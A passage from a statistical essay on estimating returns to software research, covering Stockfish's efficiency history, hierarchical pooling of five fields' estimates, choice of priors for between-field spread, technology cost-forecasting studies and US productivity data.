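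| Assumption | θ_s | Prior probability of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Record of 10 years | 8.7 | 7% |
| Record of 11 years | 9.9 | 6% |
| Compounded growth rates, 10.5 years | 5.9 | 11% |
| 130 Elo points removed for the 2020 jump, 10.5 years | 5.8 | 11% |

If the dense fit is right, an analyst with only the endpoints would therefore have started from a prior that made the true history of Stockfish look unlikely. Combining the half-Cauchy priors for β, λ and θ_s with the two growth rates, again without noise, gives a median r near 2.3 and about a 7% probability that r is below 1. Including noise would widen this distribution. In the published results, which include noise, the 5th percentile of r is 31% of the naive ratio for SAT solvers and 28% for reinforcement learning. The fitted r for chess is 34% of its naive ratio. The 90% interval from the one-observation method might just have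 included this fitted value, but the odds would have been heavily in favour of r above 1.

One more measurement halfway through the record would have helped a lot. At that point, steady growth predicts an 18-fold gain in efficiency, while the fitted law, with its fast start, predicts about 53-fold. The difference is about 155 Elo points, far more than the error in a rating based on tens of thousands of games. But it is not much larger than the 2020 jump, so a lucky advance at the wrong time could have hidden most of it.

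### Whether the slowdown is real

The low value of r depends on Stockfish's progress slowing while its testing grew. In the rough calculation, the natural logarithm of efficiency grows by about 1.8 a year at the start and 0.29 a year at the end. Later releases fit this slowdown well. *Chessformer* cites a gain of about 46 points over the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, which converts to 0.28 a year. The Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 46 points for version 18, which took nearly 17 months, so the rate was at most 0.23 a year.

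All these figures assume that an Elo point corresponds to the same amount of compute throughout, which is doubtful. According to the Stockfish project's guide, top engines draw nearly all their games from balanced positions, and these draws compress the rating gap between them. In its example, a convincing result of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws gives a gap of only about 60 points. The developers reduce the problem by starting games from lopsided positions. If some compression remains and gets worse as engines improve, measured progress slows more than real progress does, and the fitted r is too low.

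A more direct measure suggests the compression could be large. According to Stockfish's release announcement, version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The versions are just over three years apart, so a sixfold gain means growth of about 0.56 a year, with no slowdown from the long-run average. Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) put them 61 to 113 points apart, depending on the length of the games, which the Elo conversion translates into a gain of only 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold. A release announcement is weaker evidence than a careful benchmark, but the gap is wide. Timing old and new versions on the same positions would test the conversion directly.

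### What chess implies for the four sparse fields

If the slowdown is real, Stockfish shows how much an unobserved fast start can matter. The table gives r for each of the four fields, assuming that each, like Stockfish, began at nine times its long-run rate. The calculation uses the same noise-free relation, with β set to either 1 or the value fitted for chess.

| | Naive ratio | r if θ_s = 9 and β = 1 | r if θ_s = 9 and β = 0.476 |
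|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 2.91 | 1.79 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Only SAT solvers stay clearly above 1, and their efficiency figure is the least reliable of the four. The result for computer vision depends on β, which the vision data barely constrain. Reinforcement learning and linear programming fall well below 1 in both columns because their total gains are too small to outweigh a fast start.

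There is no particular reason to think all four fields started this way. Stockfish is a single engine with its own testing system, so its history can't show how θ_s varies across fields. One surprising case also doesn't refute the half-Cauchy prior, which gives about a 14% probability to a departure at least this large in one direction or the other. Taking chess as typical and moving the prior for θ_s up to nine would again mean relying on one observation, this time for the starting rate.

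## One hierarchical model for five software fields

A hierarchical model estimates how much the five software fields differ from one another. An analyst can therefore use the chess result without treating one program as typical of all software.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) already applies hierarchical models to AI test scores, so that a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for a related test. A literature search found no published hierarchical model of research returns in these five software fields, so the calculations below are an illustration based on the published estimates of Erdil and colleagues.

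### The model and the shrinkage formula

The model has two levels:

y_j ~ Normal(ln r_j, s_j²)

ln r_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

In the first line, y_j is the estimate of ln r for field j, and s_j is its standard error. In the second line, the true values of ln r vary across fields around a common mean μ, with standard deviation τ, the between-field spread. The model uses logarithms because r must be positive and because, on a log scale, an r of 2 is as far above 1 as an r of 0.5 is below it.

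If we knew μ and τ, the best estimate for each field would be a weighted average of its own result and the common mean:

estimate of ln r_j = w_j y_j + (1 − w_j) μ, where w_j = τ²/(τ² + s_j²)

Statisticians call this movement towards the mean shrinkage, or partial pooling. If τ is zero, every w_j is zero and all fields get the same r, which is full pooling. If τ is infinite, every w_j is 1 and no field affects any other, which is no pooling.

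A tutorial from Stan, a free statistics program, shows how partial pooling can improve predictions. It uses the first 45 attempts of 18 baseball players in 1970 to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season. If we predict that each player will keep his early average, the typical (root-mean-square) error, calculated from the tutorial's figures, is 0.069. Predicting the overall average of 0.265 for everyone cuts the error to 0.040, and the partially pooled estimates cut it slightly further, to 0.039. Pooling helps here because the early differences between players were mostly luck. But the 18 players were all doing the same task under the same scoring rules, while our five fields have different measures of progress.

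The parameter τ sets how much r varies between fields. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter in Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) calculate this spread for the same two-level model, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. With τ = 0.5, 95% of true values lie within a factor of 2.7 of the centre, and two fields picked at random typically differ by a factor of 1.6. With τ = 1, these factors rise to 7.1 and 2.6.

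### The five-field calculation

For the four sparse fields, y comes from the published posterior median, and s is the width of the 90% interval on the log scale divided by 3.29, because a normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For chess, y is the logarithm of 0.825, and s is the standard error, 0.15, divided by 0.825.

The next step is to estimate τ. The DerSimonian–Laird method, a standard one in meta-analysis, starts by supposing that τ is zero. It averages the five values of y, weighting each by 1/s², and then adds up their squared distances from that average with the same weights. If sampling noise were the only reason the fields differed, this total would be about 4 on average, one less than the number of fields. The actual total is 8.7. The method chooses τ to account for the excess:

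τ² = (8.7 − 4)/25.9 ≈ 0.18, so τ ≈ 0.43

The divisor of 25.9 depends only on the standard errors. With this τ, the average r (the exponential of μ) is 1.36.

| | y | s | Weight on own result | r alone | r after pooling | 90% interval after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 63% | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.89–2.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.63 | 31% | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0.74–2.75 |
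| SAT solvers | 1.26 | 0.51 | 41% | 3.54 | 2.01 | 1.10–3.66 |
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.08 | 1.29 | 0.64–2.60 |
| Chess | −0.19 | 0.18 | 85% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67–1.18 |

Pooling changes the estimate for SAT solvers the most, from 3.54 to 2.01, because that estimate is both extreme and noisy. The chess estimate hardly changes. Linear programming gains the most precision, with the ratio of the upper to the lower end of its interval falling from 12.6 to about four. Vision gains little precision because its own data already count for more than the pool.

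For a sixth field with no data of its own, the best guess for r is the average, 1.36. This guess is uncertain because the field will differ from the average by an amount with standard deviation τ, and because the average itself has a standard error of 0.27. Together these give a standard deviation of 0.51 in ln r and a 90% range for r from 0.59 to 3.1.

This range depends heavily on τ:

| τ | Average r | 90% range for a new field | Chance that r > 1 | Chance that r > 3 |
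|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 0.85–1.37 | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 0.43 | 1.36 | 0.59–3.1 | 73% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.23–9.2 | 63% | 26% |

The average rises with τ because the weight on chess, which has the lowest and most precise result, falls from 64% at τ = 0 to 24% at τ = 1.

The value of τ barely affects the chance that r exceeds 1, but it matters a great deal for higher thresholds. If fixed experimental compute raises the threshold to about 3, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, the chance that a new field passes it is 6% with τ = 0.43 and 26% with τ = 1.

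### The prior already inside the inputs

The first line of the model should use a likelihood for each field. For the four sparse fields, Erdil and colleagues publish posteriors, which already include a prior. Treating these posteriors as likelihoods therefore counts the prior four times.

Their prior on r itself distorts the results only slightly because it is very wide, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in ln r. Measured by precision (1/s²), it accounts for only 2% of the vision result and 12% of the linear programming result. Removing it would raise the linear programming result from 1.08 to about 1.09.

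The prior on the starting-rate factor is a bigger problem. An analyst can't subtract it out, because each sparse field would have almost no estimate without it. It would be better to include the starting rates in the hierarchical model too, with a common distribution across fields. But only chess has a series dense enough to estimate its starting rate well, so the analyst would have to set the spread of that distribution almost entirely by assumption.

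The normal approximation is also rough. The published posteriors have narrow centres and long tails, so s depends on which percentiles we use. The 25th and 75th percentiles give vision an s of 0.19 instead of 0.33. Using them for all four sparse fields raises τ only slightly, to 0.47, and the average r to 1.45.

The model also treats each standard error s as exact. If the standard errors are too small, τ comes out too large, because measurement error then looks like real variation between fields. They may be too small here, since the vision and SAT intervals leave out the uncertainty in their doubling times, and the bootstrap for chess probably understates its error. Doubling the chess standard error alone would lower τ to 0.29 and raise the chance that r exceeds 1 in a new field to 82%.

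### How little five fields reveal about τ

To see how fragile the estimate of 0.43 is, drop one field at a time and repeat the calculation:

| Field left out | τ | Average r | 90% range for a new field | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 1.36 | 0.59–3.1 | 73% |
| Computer vision | 0.59 | 1.40 | 0.44–4.5 | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.49 | 1.35 | 0.52–3.5 | 70% |
| Linear programming | 0.49 | 1.43 | 0.55–3.7 | 73% |
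| SAT solvers | 0 | 0.97 | 0.76–1.25 | 43% |
| Chess | 0 | 1.73 | 1.16–2.6 | 99% |

Without chess, the other four fields differ by less than their standard errors would predict, so the method estimates τ as zero. It then treats the four as repeated measurements of a single r of about 1.7, and gives a 99% chance that a new field's r is above 1. The chess estimate of 0.825 is about 2.4 standard deviations below 1.7, allowing for the error in both numbers. An analyst who had pooled the four sparse fields before seeing the chess data would have been badly overconfident.

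The data from the four sparse fields are only about 1.2 times as probable under τ = 0 as under τ = 0.43, so an estimate of zero is hardly evidence that the fields are alike. With τ = 0.43, the chess result would have been an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction. The estimate of zero also depends on how we read the intervals, since taking s from the 25th and 75th percentiles gives τ = 0.34 for the same four fields.

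Dropping SAT solvers also reduces τ to zero, but this time the average r falls to just below 1. So the evidence for any spread comes from the contrast between one high field and one low one, and the estimate for the high field, SAT solvers, relies on a doubling time that nobody measured.

The data from all five fields are also inconclusive. If τ were zero, a total of at least 8.7 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The data are 3.6 times as probable at the best-fitting value of τ as at τ = 0, and 2.7 times as probable as at τ = 1.

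### Choosing a prior for τ

Treating a single estimate of τ as exact ignores this uncertainty. A fully Bayesian analysis instead puts a prior on τ and averages the results over τ's posterior. With only five groups, the choice of that prior affects the results.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows the problem with data on coaching for a college entrance test. A uniform prior on τ works well with eight schools. With only the first three, the posterior has a very long upper tail that includes implausibly large spreads. Gelman recommends a half-Cauchy prior in such cases, with a scale somewhat above the spread the analyst expects. This removes much of the tail without constraining τ within the plausible range.

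Gelman also explains why a prior that looks neutral can fail when τ is near zero. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the data approaches a positive value, so no amount of data of this kind can rule out a τ of zero. A prior uniform in ln τ puts infinite weight near zero, so the posterior concentrates at zero, which means full pooling. The inverse-gamma priors that were once a common default have nearly the same effect. Polson and Scott (2012) also argue for the half-Cauchy over the inverse-gamma as a default. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings.

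Röver and colleagues study the pooling of two to five clinical trials, the closest case to pooling five software fields. For effects measured in logarithms, they suggest, among other priors, a half-normal with scale 0.5, which gives τ less than a 5% chance of exceeding 1. They can check this against a large archive of medical reviews, where the typical τ for one such measure is 0.28 and the 95th percentile is 1.16. There is no obvious reason why returns to software research should vary as much as the effects of medical treatments, so using this prior for software is a judgment.

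The next table applies three priors to the five fields, using approximate numerical integration.

| Prior for τ | Posterior median of τ | Chance that τ > 1 | 90% range for a new field | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.39 | 2% | 0.57–3.4 | 72% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.39 | 5% | 0.53–3.7 | 71% |
| Uniform | 0.59 | 21% | 0.31–6.7 | 68% |

The first two priors give similar ranges, both a little wider than the range from the single estimate of τ. The uniform prior roughly doubles the upper end. Gelman expects a uniform prior to overestimate τ when there are four or five groups, and so to shrink the estimates too little.

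Röver and colleagues regard overestimating τ as less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ keeps the analysis closer to treating each study separately. That makes sense for a clinical trial with its own data, but less so for a forecast about a field with no data, where a larger τ also puts more probability on very high returns. People worried about runaway acceleration and people sceptical of it would disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating τ is more cautious.

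### Whether the five fields belong together

The second line of the model assumes that the fields are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular field's r to be higher or lower than the rest. Exchangeable fields can still have very different values of r, since τ can be large.

Pooling has some historical support. Hernandez and Brown cite Katja Grace's 2013 comparison of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming and SAT solvers over several decades. Algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, a narrow range for such different problems. But r depends on both the growth of efficiency and the research behind it, and the comparison covers only the growth of efficiency. Hernandez and Brown add that most of the estimates required a lot of judgment. For chess and Go, for example, Grace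 credited software with whatever progress hardware couldn't explain.

The first difficulty is that the measures of efficiency (training compute, training samples, solving time and converted playing strength) need not rise in proportion to one another. If one measure grows as the square of another, its r doubles, which adds 0.69 to ln r. This is more than the estimated τ, so differences between the measures could produce all the observed spread.

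The research inputs differ too. The lowest estimate comes from chess, the only field with a different input measure and statistical method, and we can't tell whether the subject, the input or the method makes it low. The method could matter a lot. In the rough calculation for Stockfish, the endpoints alone gave a median r near 2.3. If we use that in the model instead of the chess estimate of 0.825, τ is zero for any plausible standard error, and the five fields look alike.

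An analyst who expects AI to differ from other software can model it as a separate group. Estimated returns average 1.47 for computer vision and reinforcement learning and 1.40 for the other three fields. This gap is tiny, but its standard error is so large that the true average for the AI fields could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 times that of the others. A model could in principle also adjust for the type of efficiency measure, the type of input and the estimation method, but five results are too few to estimate all three adjustments and the spread across fields.

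The fields in the pool may also not be representative, because Erdil and colleagues could only use fields where someone had thought software progress worth measuring. If researchers prefer to measure fields that are improving quickly, the average will be too high for a field chosen for other reasons.

### Errors that all the author counts share

Pooling reduces errors that differ from field to field, because they partly cancel. It can't reduce an error that pushes every field the same way. To see this, add a shared error b to the first line of the model:

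y_j = ln r_j + b + e_j

Here e_j is the error specific to field j. Averaging over many fields brings the mean of e_j towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared error b. τ doesn't capture b either, because b cancels when we compare fields that share it. However many fields we include, they could agree closely and all be wrong by the same factor.

Author counts could easily produce such an error. If the database covers recent papers more completely than old ones, measured growth in authors is too high in all four sparse fields, and the estimate of r is too low. If the typical author had more assistants or more computing power each year, effective research input grew faster than the author count, and the estimate of r is too high.

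Without chess and with τ = 0, the average r of 1.73 has a standard error of 0.24 in logarithms and a 90% interval of 1.16–2.6, before allowing for the shared error b. If b has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.38 and the interval widens to 0.92–3.3, which includes 1. That standard deviation means a 90% chance that the shared error is less than a factor of 1.64 in either direction. Adding a hundred more fields with the same kind of author count would nearly eliminate the field-specific part of the error, but the standard error could not fall below 0.3.

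Chess doesn't share this error, so in principle we could use it to estimate b. For b to explain the whole gap between chess and the other four fields, the logarithm of effective research input must have grown about 2.1 times as fast as the logarithm of the number of authors. In vision, effective input would have had to nearly quadruple every year for ten years. A workforce can't grow that fast, though the computing power used in its experiments perhaps could. But with only one field for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the author counts and how much from chess itself.

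The prior on the starting rate causes a second shared error. If software fields generally start well above their long-run rate, as Stockfish seems to have done, all four sparse estimates are too high. Again, the fields would agree with one another, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### The case for pooling anyway

These objections are reasons to distrust the pooled interval as it stands, but they don't favour estimating the fields separately. Separate estimation is equivalent to setting τ to infinity, which assumes that nothing learned about SAT solvers or chess is relevant to linear programming. That is hard to believe, because all five fields involve people searching for better algorithms on hardware that improved throughout the period. The separate estimates also have the same problems with author counts and starting rates.

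*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, does the opposite and informally pools the fields completely. It summarises Erdil and colleagues' results as returns of about 1.25 across several software fields, including vision and chess. That is close to the hierarchical average of 1.36. *GATE* derives β from the 1.25 figure and allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. A hierarchical model would let users of *GATE* see how much of that uncertainty comes from differences between fields and how much from noise within them.

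Pooling helps the noisiest fields most and has a limited benefit for the rest. Röver and colleagues show that even infinitely many perfectly measured studies would leave us uncertain about a new one, because it still differs from the average by an amount with standard deviation τ. In this example, τ = 0.43, so the best possible pool would provide as much information as one direct measurement of the field with a standard error of 0.43. The vision data already have a smaller standard error, s = 0.33, which a perfect pool would cut only to 0.26. Better data on the field itself therefore usually help more than additional fields.

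How much to shrink the estimates then depends on what the analyst believes about τ, so it is reasonable to report results for several values. For linear programming, pooling narrows the interval to about a fourfold range with τ = 0.43, but only to about an eightfold range with τ = 1. The extra precision at τ = 0.43 comes from the belief that fields are fairly similar, which five results can't confirm. It is even harder to decide whether the United States economy belongs in the pool as a sixth group, because including it widens the meaning of "field" well beyond software.

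### Pooling λ alone

A more selective approach pools only λ and gives each field its own β, because λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work, which may depend on how research is organised and so be similar across fields. β measures how fast a problem gets harder, which seems more likely to depend on the problem. *GATE* similarly assumes a λ of 0.4 and divides it by returns of 1.25 to get a β of 0.32 for software.

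The four sparse fields contain very little information about λ. Their posterior medians range from 1.26 to 2.14, but each interval's upper end is at least twenty times its lower end. The prior accounts for 36% to 44% of the precision of these estimates, far more than it does for r. Treating them as four independent measurements would count that prior four times and make it look like evidence. Most of the information about λ comes from chess, where the estimate of 0.39 is much more precise.

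So pooling λ with a small spread would mostly apply the chess value to the other fields, which makes r less certain. In the noise-free relation from the sparse fields, a low λ makes a field return slowly to its long-run path, so an unknown starting rate has more effect on r. For vision with β = 1, moving the starting rate from three times the long-run rate to a third of it raises r from 1.28 to 1.62. With λ fixed at 0.39 and β free to adjust, the same change raises r from 1.02 to 2.33 for vision and from 0.72 to 3.8 for linear programming.

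The chess value of λ may be the wrong one to apply to the other fields, because it describes the response to more tests, while effort in those fields is measured in authors. If each doubling of authors produced only half a doubling of tests, a λ of 0.39 for tests would correspond to about 0.2 for authors. Pooling λ makes sense only across fields that use the same measure of research effort, and the four fields that do so here provide almost no information about λ.

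## Tests of pooling on the cost histories of other technologies

Five software fields are too few to test whether pooling improves forecasts. Researchers who study the costs of products such as chemicals, memory chips and solar panels have dozens of yearly series, many under 20 years long. They test their methods by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

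### Pooling the forecast errors

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for how costs fall, using 10 to 39 years of data on unit cost and production for each of 62 technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while under Wright's law it does so with each doubling of cumulative production.

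They fitted each formula to each technology separately, using all the data before a chosen year, and then forecast every later year in the record. They repeated this for each possible starting year. The rates of progress therefore stayed specific to each technology, and only the forecast errors went into a shared model:

√|error| = (a_f + a_d) + (b_f + b_d) h

Here h is the number of years ahead, and the error is the difference between the actual and predicted logarithms (base 10) of cost. a_f and b_f depend on the formula. a_d and b_d are adjustments for each technology, drawn from a common distribution, much as each field's r is in the hierarchical model of software. Once one formula was dropped, the model used 16 parameters to describe 37,745 errors, while separate error models would have needed 620.

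For the average technology, the left side of the equation starts between 0.16 and 0.19 and rises by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast is therefore off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The adjustments for individual technologies are about as large as these averages, and about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. All but one of the 62 technologies fall inside the region that should contain 95% of them under the model. This supports the shape of the common distribution, but it is not an independent test, because Nagy and colleagues fitted the model to the same errors.

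The formula they dropped, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors on later ones. They blame overfitting, and say the failure shows how hard it is to separate learning from progress that has other causes. An analyst has much the same problem when using a short series to estimate λ and β separately. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested forecasts of when various capabilities would advance, using 2,393 predictions over 19 years. Adding twenty product indicators to four measures of past progress made the forecasts less accurate in most years, and made the higher-probability forecasts overconfident.

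### Sharing one noise parameter

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and predicted how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with a trend:

ln p_t = ln p_(t−1) + d + v_t + φ v_(t−1)

Here p is cost, d is the average yearly change, and v is a random shock. The parameter φ (phi) determines how much of one year's shock carries over into the next year's change. Each technology has its own d and volatility K, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. All technologies share the same φ, because the series are too short to estimate it separately for each one.

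They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each hindcast, they averaged five consecutive yearly changes to estimate d, then extended that trend up to 20 years ahead. Moving the five-year window through every series gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the K measured in the same window, which puts steady and volatile technologies on one scale. If φ were zero, the average squared error should then be

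((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (h + h²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used, here five. The h term comes from shocks after the forecast date, and h²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. The factor in front allows for K being an estimate too. For a ten-year forecast, two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, so typical errors were about 40% larger. But the errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, and setting φ to 0.63 matched them well at almost every horizon. With that value, the distribution of errors was also close to the predicted one. If the model were right, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

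Farmer and Lafond chose φ = 0.63 to match these same errors, so the agreement in overall size does not test the model. The agreement in shape is better evidence, because adjusting a single number could easily have failed to match the errors at all 20 horizons. It is less clear that φ measures what it is meant to. Estimates from the individual series average about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the forecast errors. The higher value may be making up for other faults in the model, such as ignoring changes in trend.

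They also used each technology's whole history to decide whether to include it, which excluded nuclear power and crude oil, for example, because their costs rose over the record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the hindcasts probably look somewhat better than real forecasts would have. Even among the selected technologies, progress tended to be slower than predicted more than 11 years ahead, though few series are long enough to show this.

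Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that renewable energy costs have so far typically stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts made in advance with the method. The intervals are wide, though. The original solar forecast predicted that costs would fall by about 10% a year from 2013, but still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

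### Why the noise is safer to share than the rate

If φ is wrong for some technology, its forecast interval is too wide or too narrow, but the central forecast stays the same. The error in width is also limited when φ is positive, because raising φ from 0 to 0.63 widens a long-range interval by nearly 40%, and no higher value would widen it much more. An error in a shared rate of progress shifts the central forecast by more each year. An error in a shared r can put the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

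The cost data also support a common pattern of noise much better than a common rate of progress. After scaling by K, errors from very different technologies follow roughly the same distribution, but the technologies' rates of progress differ enormously. The natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year for DNA sequencing and by 0.01 a year for carbon black, a pigment.

Farmer and Lafond did not pool the rates, but their published estimates allow a rough calculation of how pooling would have performed. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, with rates centred on about 0.06 a year. From these 39 alone, an analyst would expect 95% of new technologies to have rates between about 0.02 and 0.17. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing have rates from 0.36 to 0.84, far above that range. The 39 series would have given a precise estimate of the spread among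 chemicals and metals, but one that was badly wrong for electronics.

Shrinkage would then have made the forecasts for electronics too pessimistic. The cost of memory chips fell at a long-run rate of 0.45 a year. If an analyst had measured that rate over five yearly changes and shrunk it towards the average for chemicals and metals, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.2. The forecast would then have been a seven- to elevenfold fall in cost over a decade, compared with about ninetyfold at the long-run rate.

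Pooling the rates only among the chemicals and metals would probably have helped, cutting typical ten-year errors by roughly a fifth to a quarter. When a product's rate is estimated from only five yearly changes, its uncertainty is about as large as the true differences between products. The benefit of pooling therefore depends on choosing the right group in advance.

Large differences in rates of progress do not imply equally large differences in r, because fast-improving fields may also have had faster growth in research input. For example, efficiency in computer vision doubles about eight times as fast as in linear programming, but the two fields have nearly the same naive ratio. This is a reason to pool r rather than the rate of progress. The cost studies can't confirm that pooling r works, because they have no data on research input.

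### Borrowing the noise for software

An analyst can't use the method directly on the four sparse software fields, because it needs at least four yearly changes to measure K and predict the size of the errors, and these fields have one average growth rate each. But Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. An analyst can use this relation to estimate how much luck might have affected each software field's growth rate, without assuming anything about the field's r.

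The table applies the relation with φ = 0.63. The luck column gives the standard error that luck would cause in the logarithm of the naive ratio. The last column gives the total uncertainty in ln r from the published posteriors of Erdil and colleagues.

| | Growth in efficiency per year (natural log) | Years | Error from luck | Published uncertainty in ln r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
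| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 21 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

For computer vision, luck alone would account for all the published uncertainty and leave none for the unknown starting rate, which suggests that the published interval may be too narrow. But the calculation may overstate the problem. A lucky gain is permanent in a random walk, but under the Jones law it makes later progress harder and so partly cancels out. Vision also improved faster than any of the 53 technologies, so the relation between volatility and speed may not hold for it.

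### One model for every country

Baumgärtner and Farmer pool other parameters as well as the noise. They forecast solar and wind costs for individual countries, including the cost of everything in a project except the panels or turbines, such as installation and permits. For this part, they model the gap between each country's cost and the global average on a log scale. In the model, every country keeps on average 85% of its gap from one year to the next for solar and 70% for wind, and no parameter is specific to a country. They argue that earlier studies, which fitted a separate model to each country, had too many parameters for the data and overfitted.

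They estimated the model on five-year windows and tested it on all later years. Two years ahead, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was about 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. These correlations show that the gaps persist, but they are a weak test of the shared rule. The model predicts that every country keeps the same fraction of its gap, and multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change a correlation, so almost any fraction would have given the same result. The correlations also don't show how much worse separate models would have done.

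Pooling is easier to justify here than it is for software. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that costs converge across countries because countries buy similar equipment and can copy each other's methods. There is no obvious reason for the r of a SAT solver to move towards that of a chess engine.

Because of the same links between countries, the data contain less independent information than the number of series suggests. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that the raw series for solar costs other than panels, which cover 42 countries, contain only as much information as about 5 independent series. Subtracting the global average raises this to about 15. The five software fields share errors, so they may also provide less information than five independent fields would.

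### Cost forecasts and the response to research

All these studies forecast costs, not the response to research. A product can get cheaper without new research, for example because factories grow or materials cost less. A method can also forecast costs well without identifying what drives them, as long as those drivers keep growing as before.

Tests of Wright's law come closest to testing how costs respond to effort, because many economists treat cumulative production as a measure of accumulated experience. The law's exponent is the percentage fall in cost for each 1% rise in cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The fitted exponent was therefore close to the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of production, which has the same form as the naive ratio for r.

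Under those conditions, information about production adds little to a forecast. Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's law in their hindcasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied the random-walk method to both laws and also found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law had a small advantage at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

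The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly grew much faster, but Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few cases of production departing from exponential growth to tell the laws apart. Wartime production is one such case, and Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that stimulating demand lowered costs, although a plain time trend predicted costs about equally well. Automated research would be a similar break with the past, so a method's success in predicting costs along a steady trend is little evidence that it would work after such a break.

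Having fewer series also makes the between-field spread harder to estimate. Even if every field's r were known exactly, the standard error of the estimated spread would be about 35% with five fields, compared with about 10% with 53. An analyst with 53 technologies can also see that electronics and chemicals form separate groups, whereas with five software fields, two such groups could easily look like one group with a wide spread.

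## The United States economy as a source of priors

National accounts include data on research input, which the cost records of chemicals and solar panels lack. Economists have used these accounts to estimate r for the whole United States over a period of more than eighty years, far longer than any software record covers. The estimates are around 0.25 to 0.32, well below 1, and a forecaster could centre a prior for AI on them.

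### How economists measured research in the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known estimate. It measures efficiency with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain. If a country produces 2% more with the same workers, machines and buildings, its TFP has risen by 2%. Economists use TFP as a rough index of the stock of useful ideas.

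In a 2017 working paper also called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure TFP growth using an official series for private businesses from 1950 and the economist Robert Gordon's figures for the 1930s and 1940s, averaged by decade. For research input, they take national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of "effective researchers", or how many researchers the money could have hired. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that this is not a headcount, because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

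Since the 1930s, the number of effective researchers has risen 23-fold, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. TFP growth per effective researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call research productivity, has therefore fallen 41-fold. They assume that λ = 1, so research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), and β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of TFP. With research productivity falling about 5% a year and TFP growing about 1.5%, β is a little over 3. The working paper puts it at 3.4. According to Erdil and colleagues, the 2020 version has 3.1, which gives

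r = λ/β = 1/3.1 ≈ 0.32

The assumption about λ has only a modest effect on r. Setting λ = 0.5 would lower β from 3.4 to about 2.0 and r from 0.29 to 0.25, according to a rough calculation from the working paper's figures.

### The 2024 re-estimate

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the same kind of data, using yearly values from 1948 to 2014. TFP grew 1.41% a year over this period and research input grew 5.15%, so the naive ratio is 0.27. They then used maximum likelihood, without a prior, to fit a version of the law with normally distributed noise.

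| | Best fit | Standard error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, if λ is positive | 0.251 | 0.056 |

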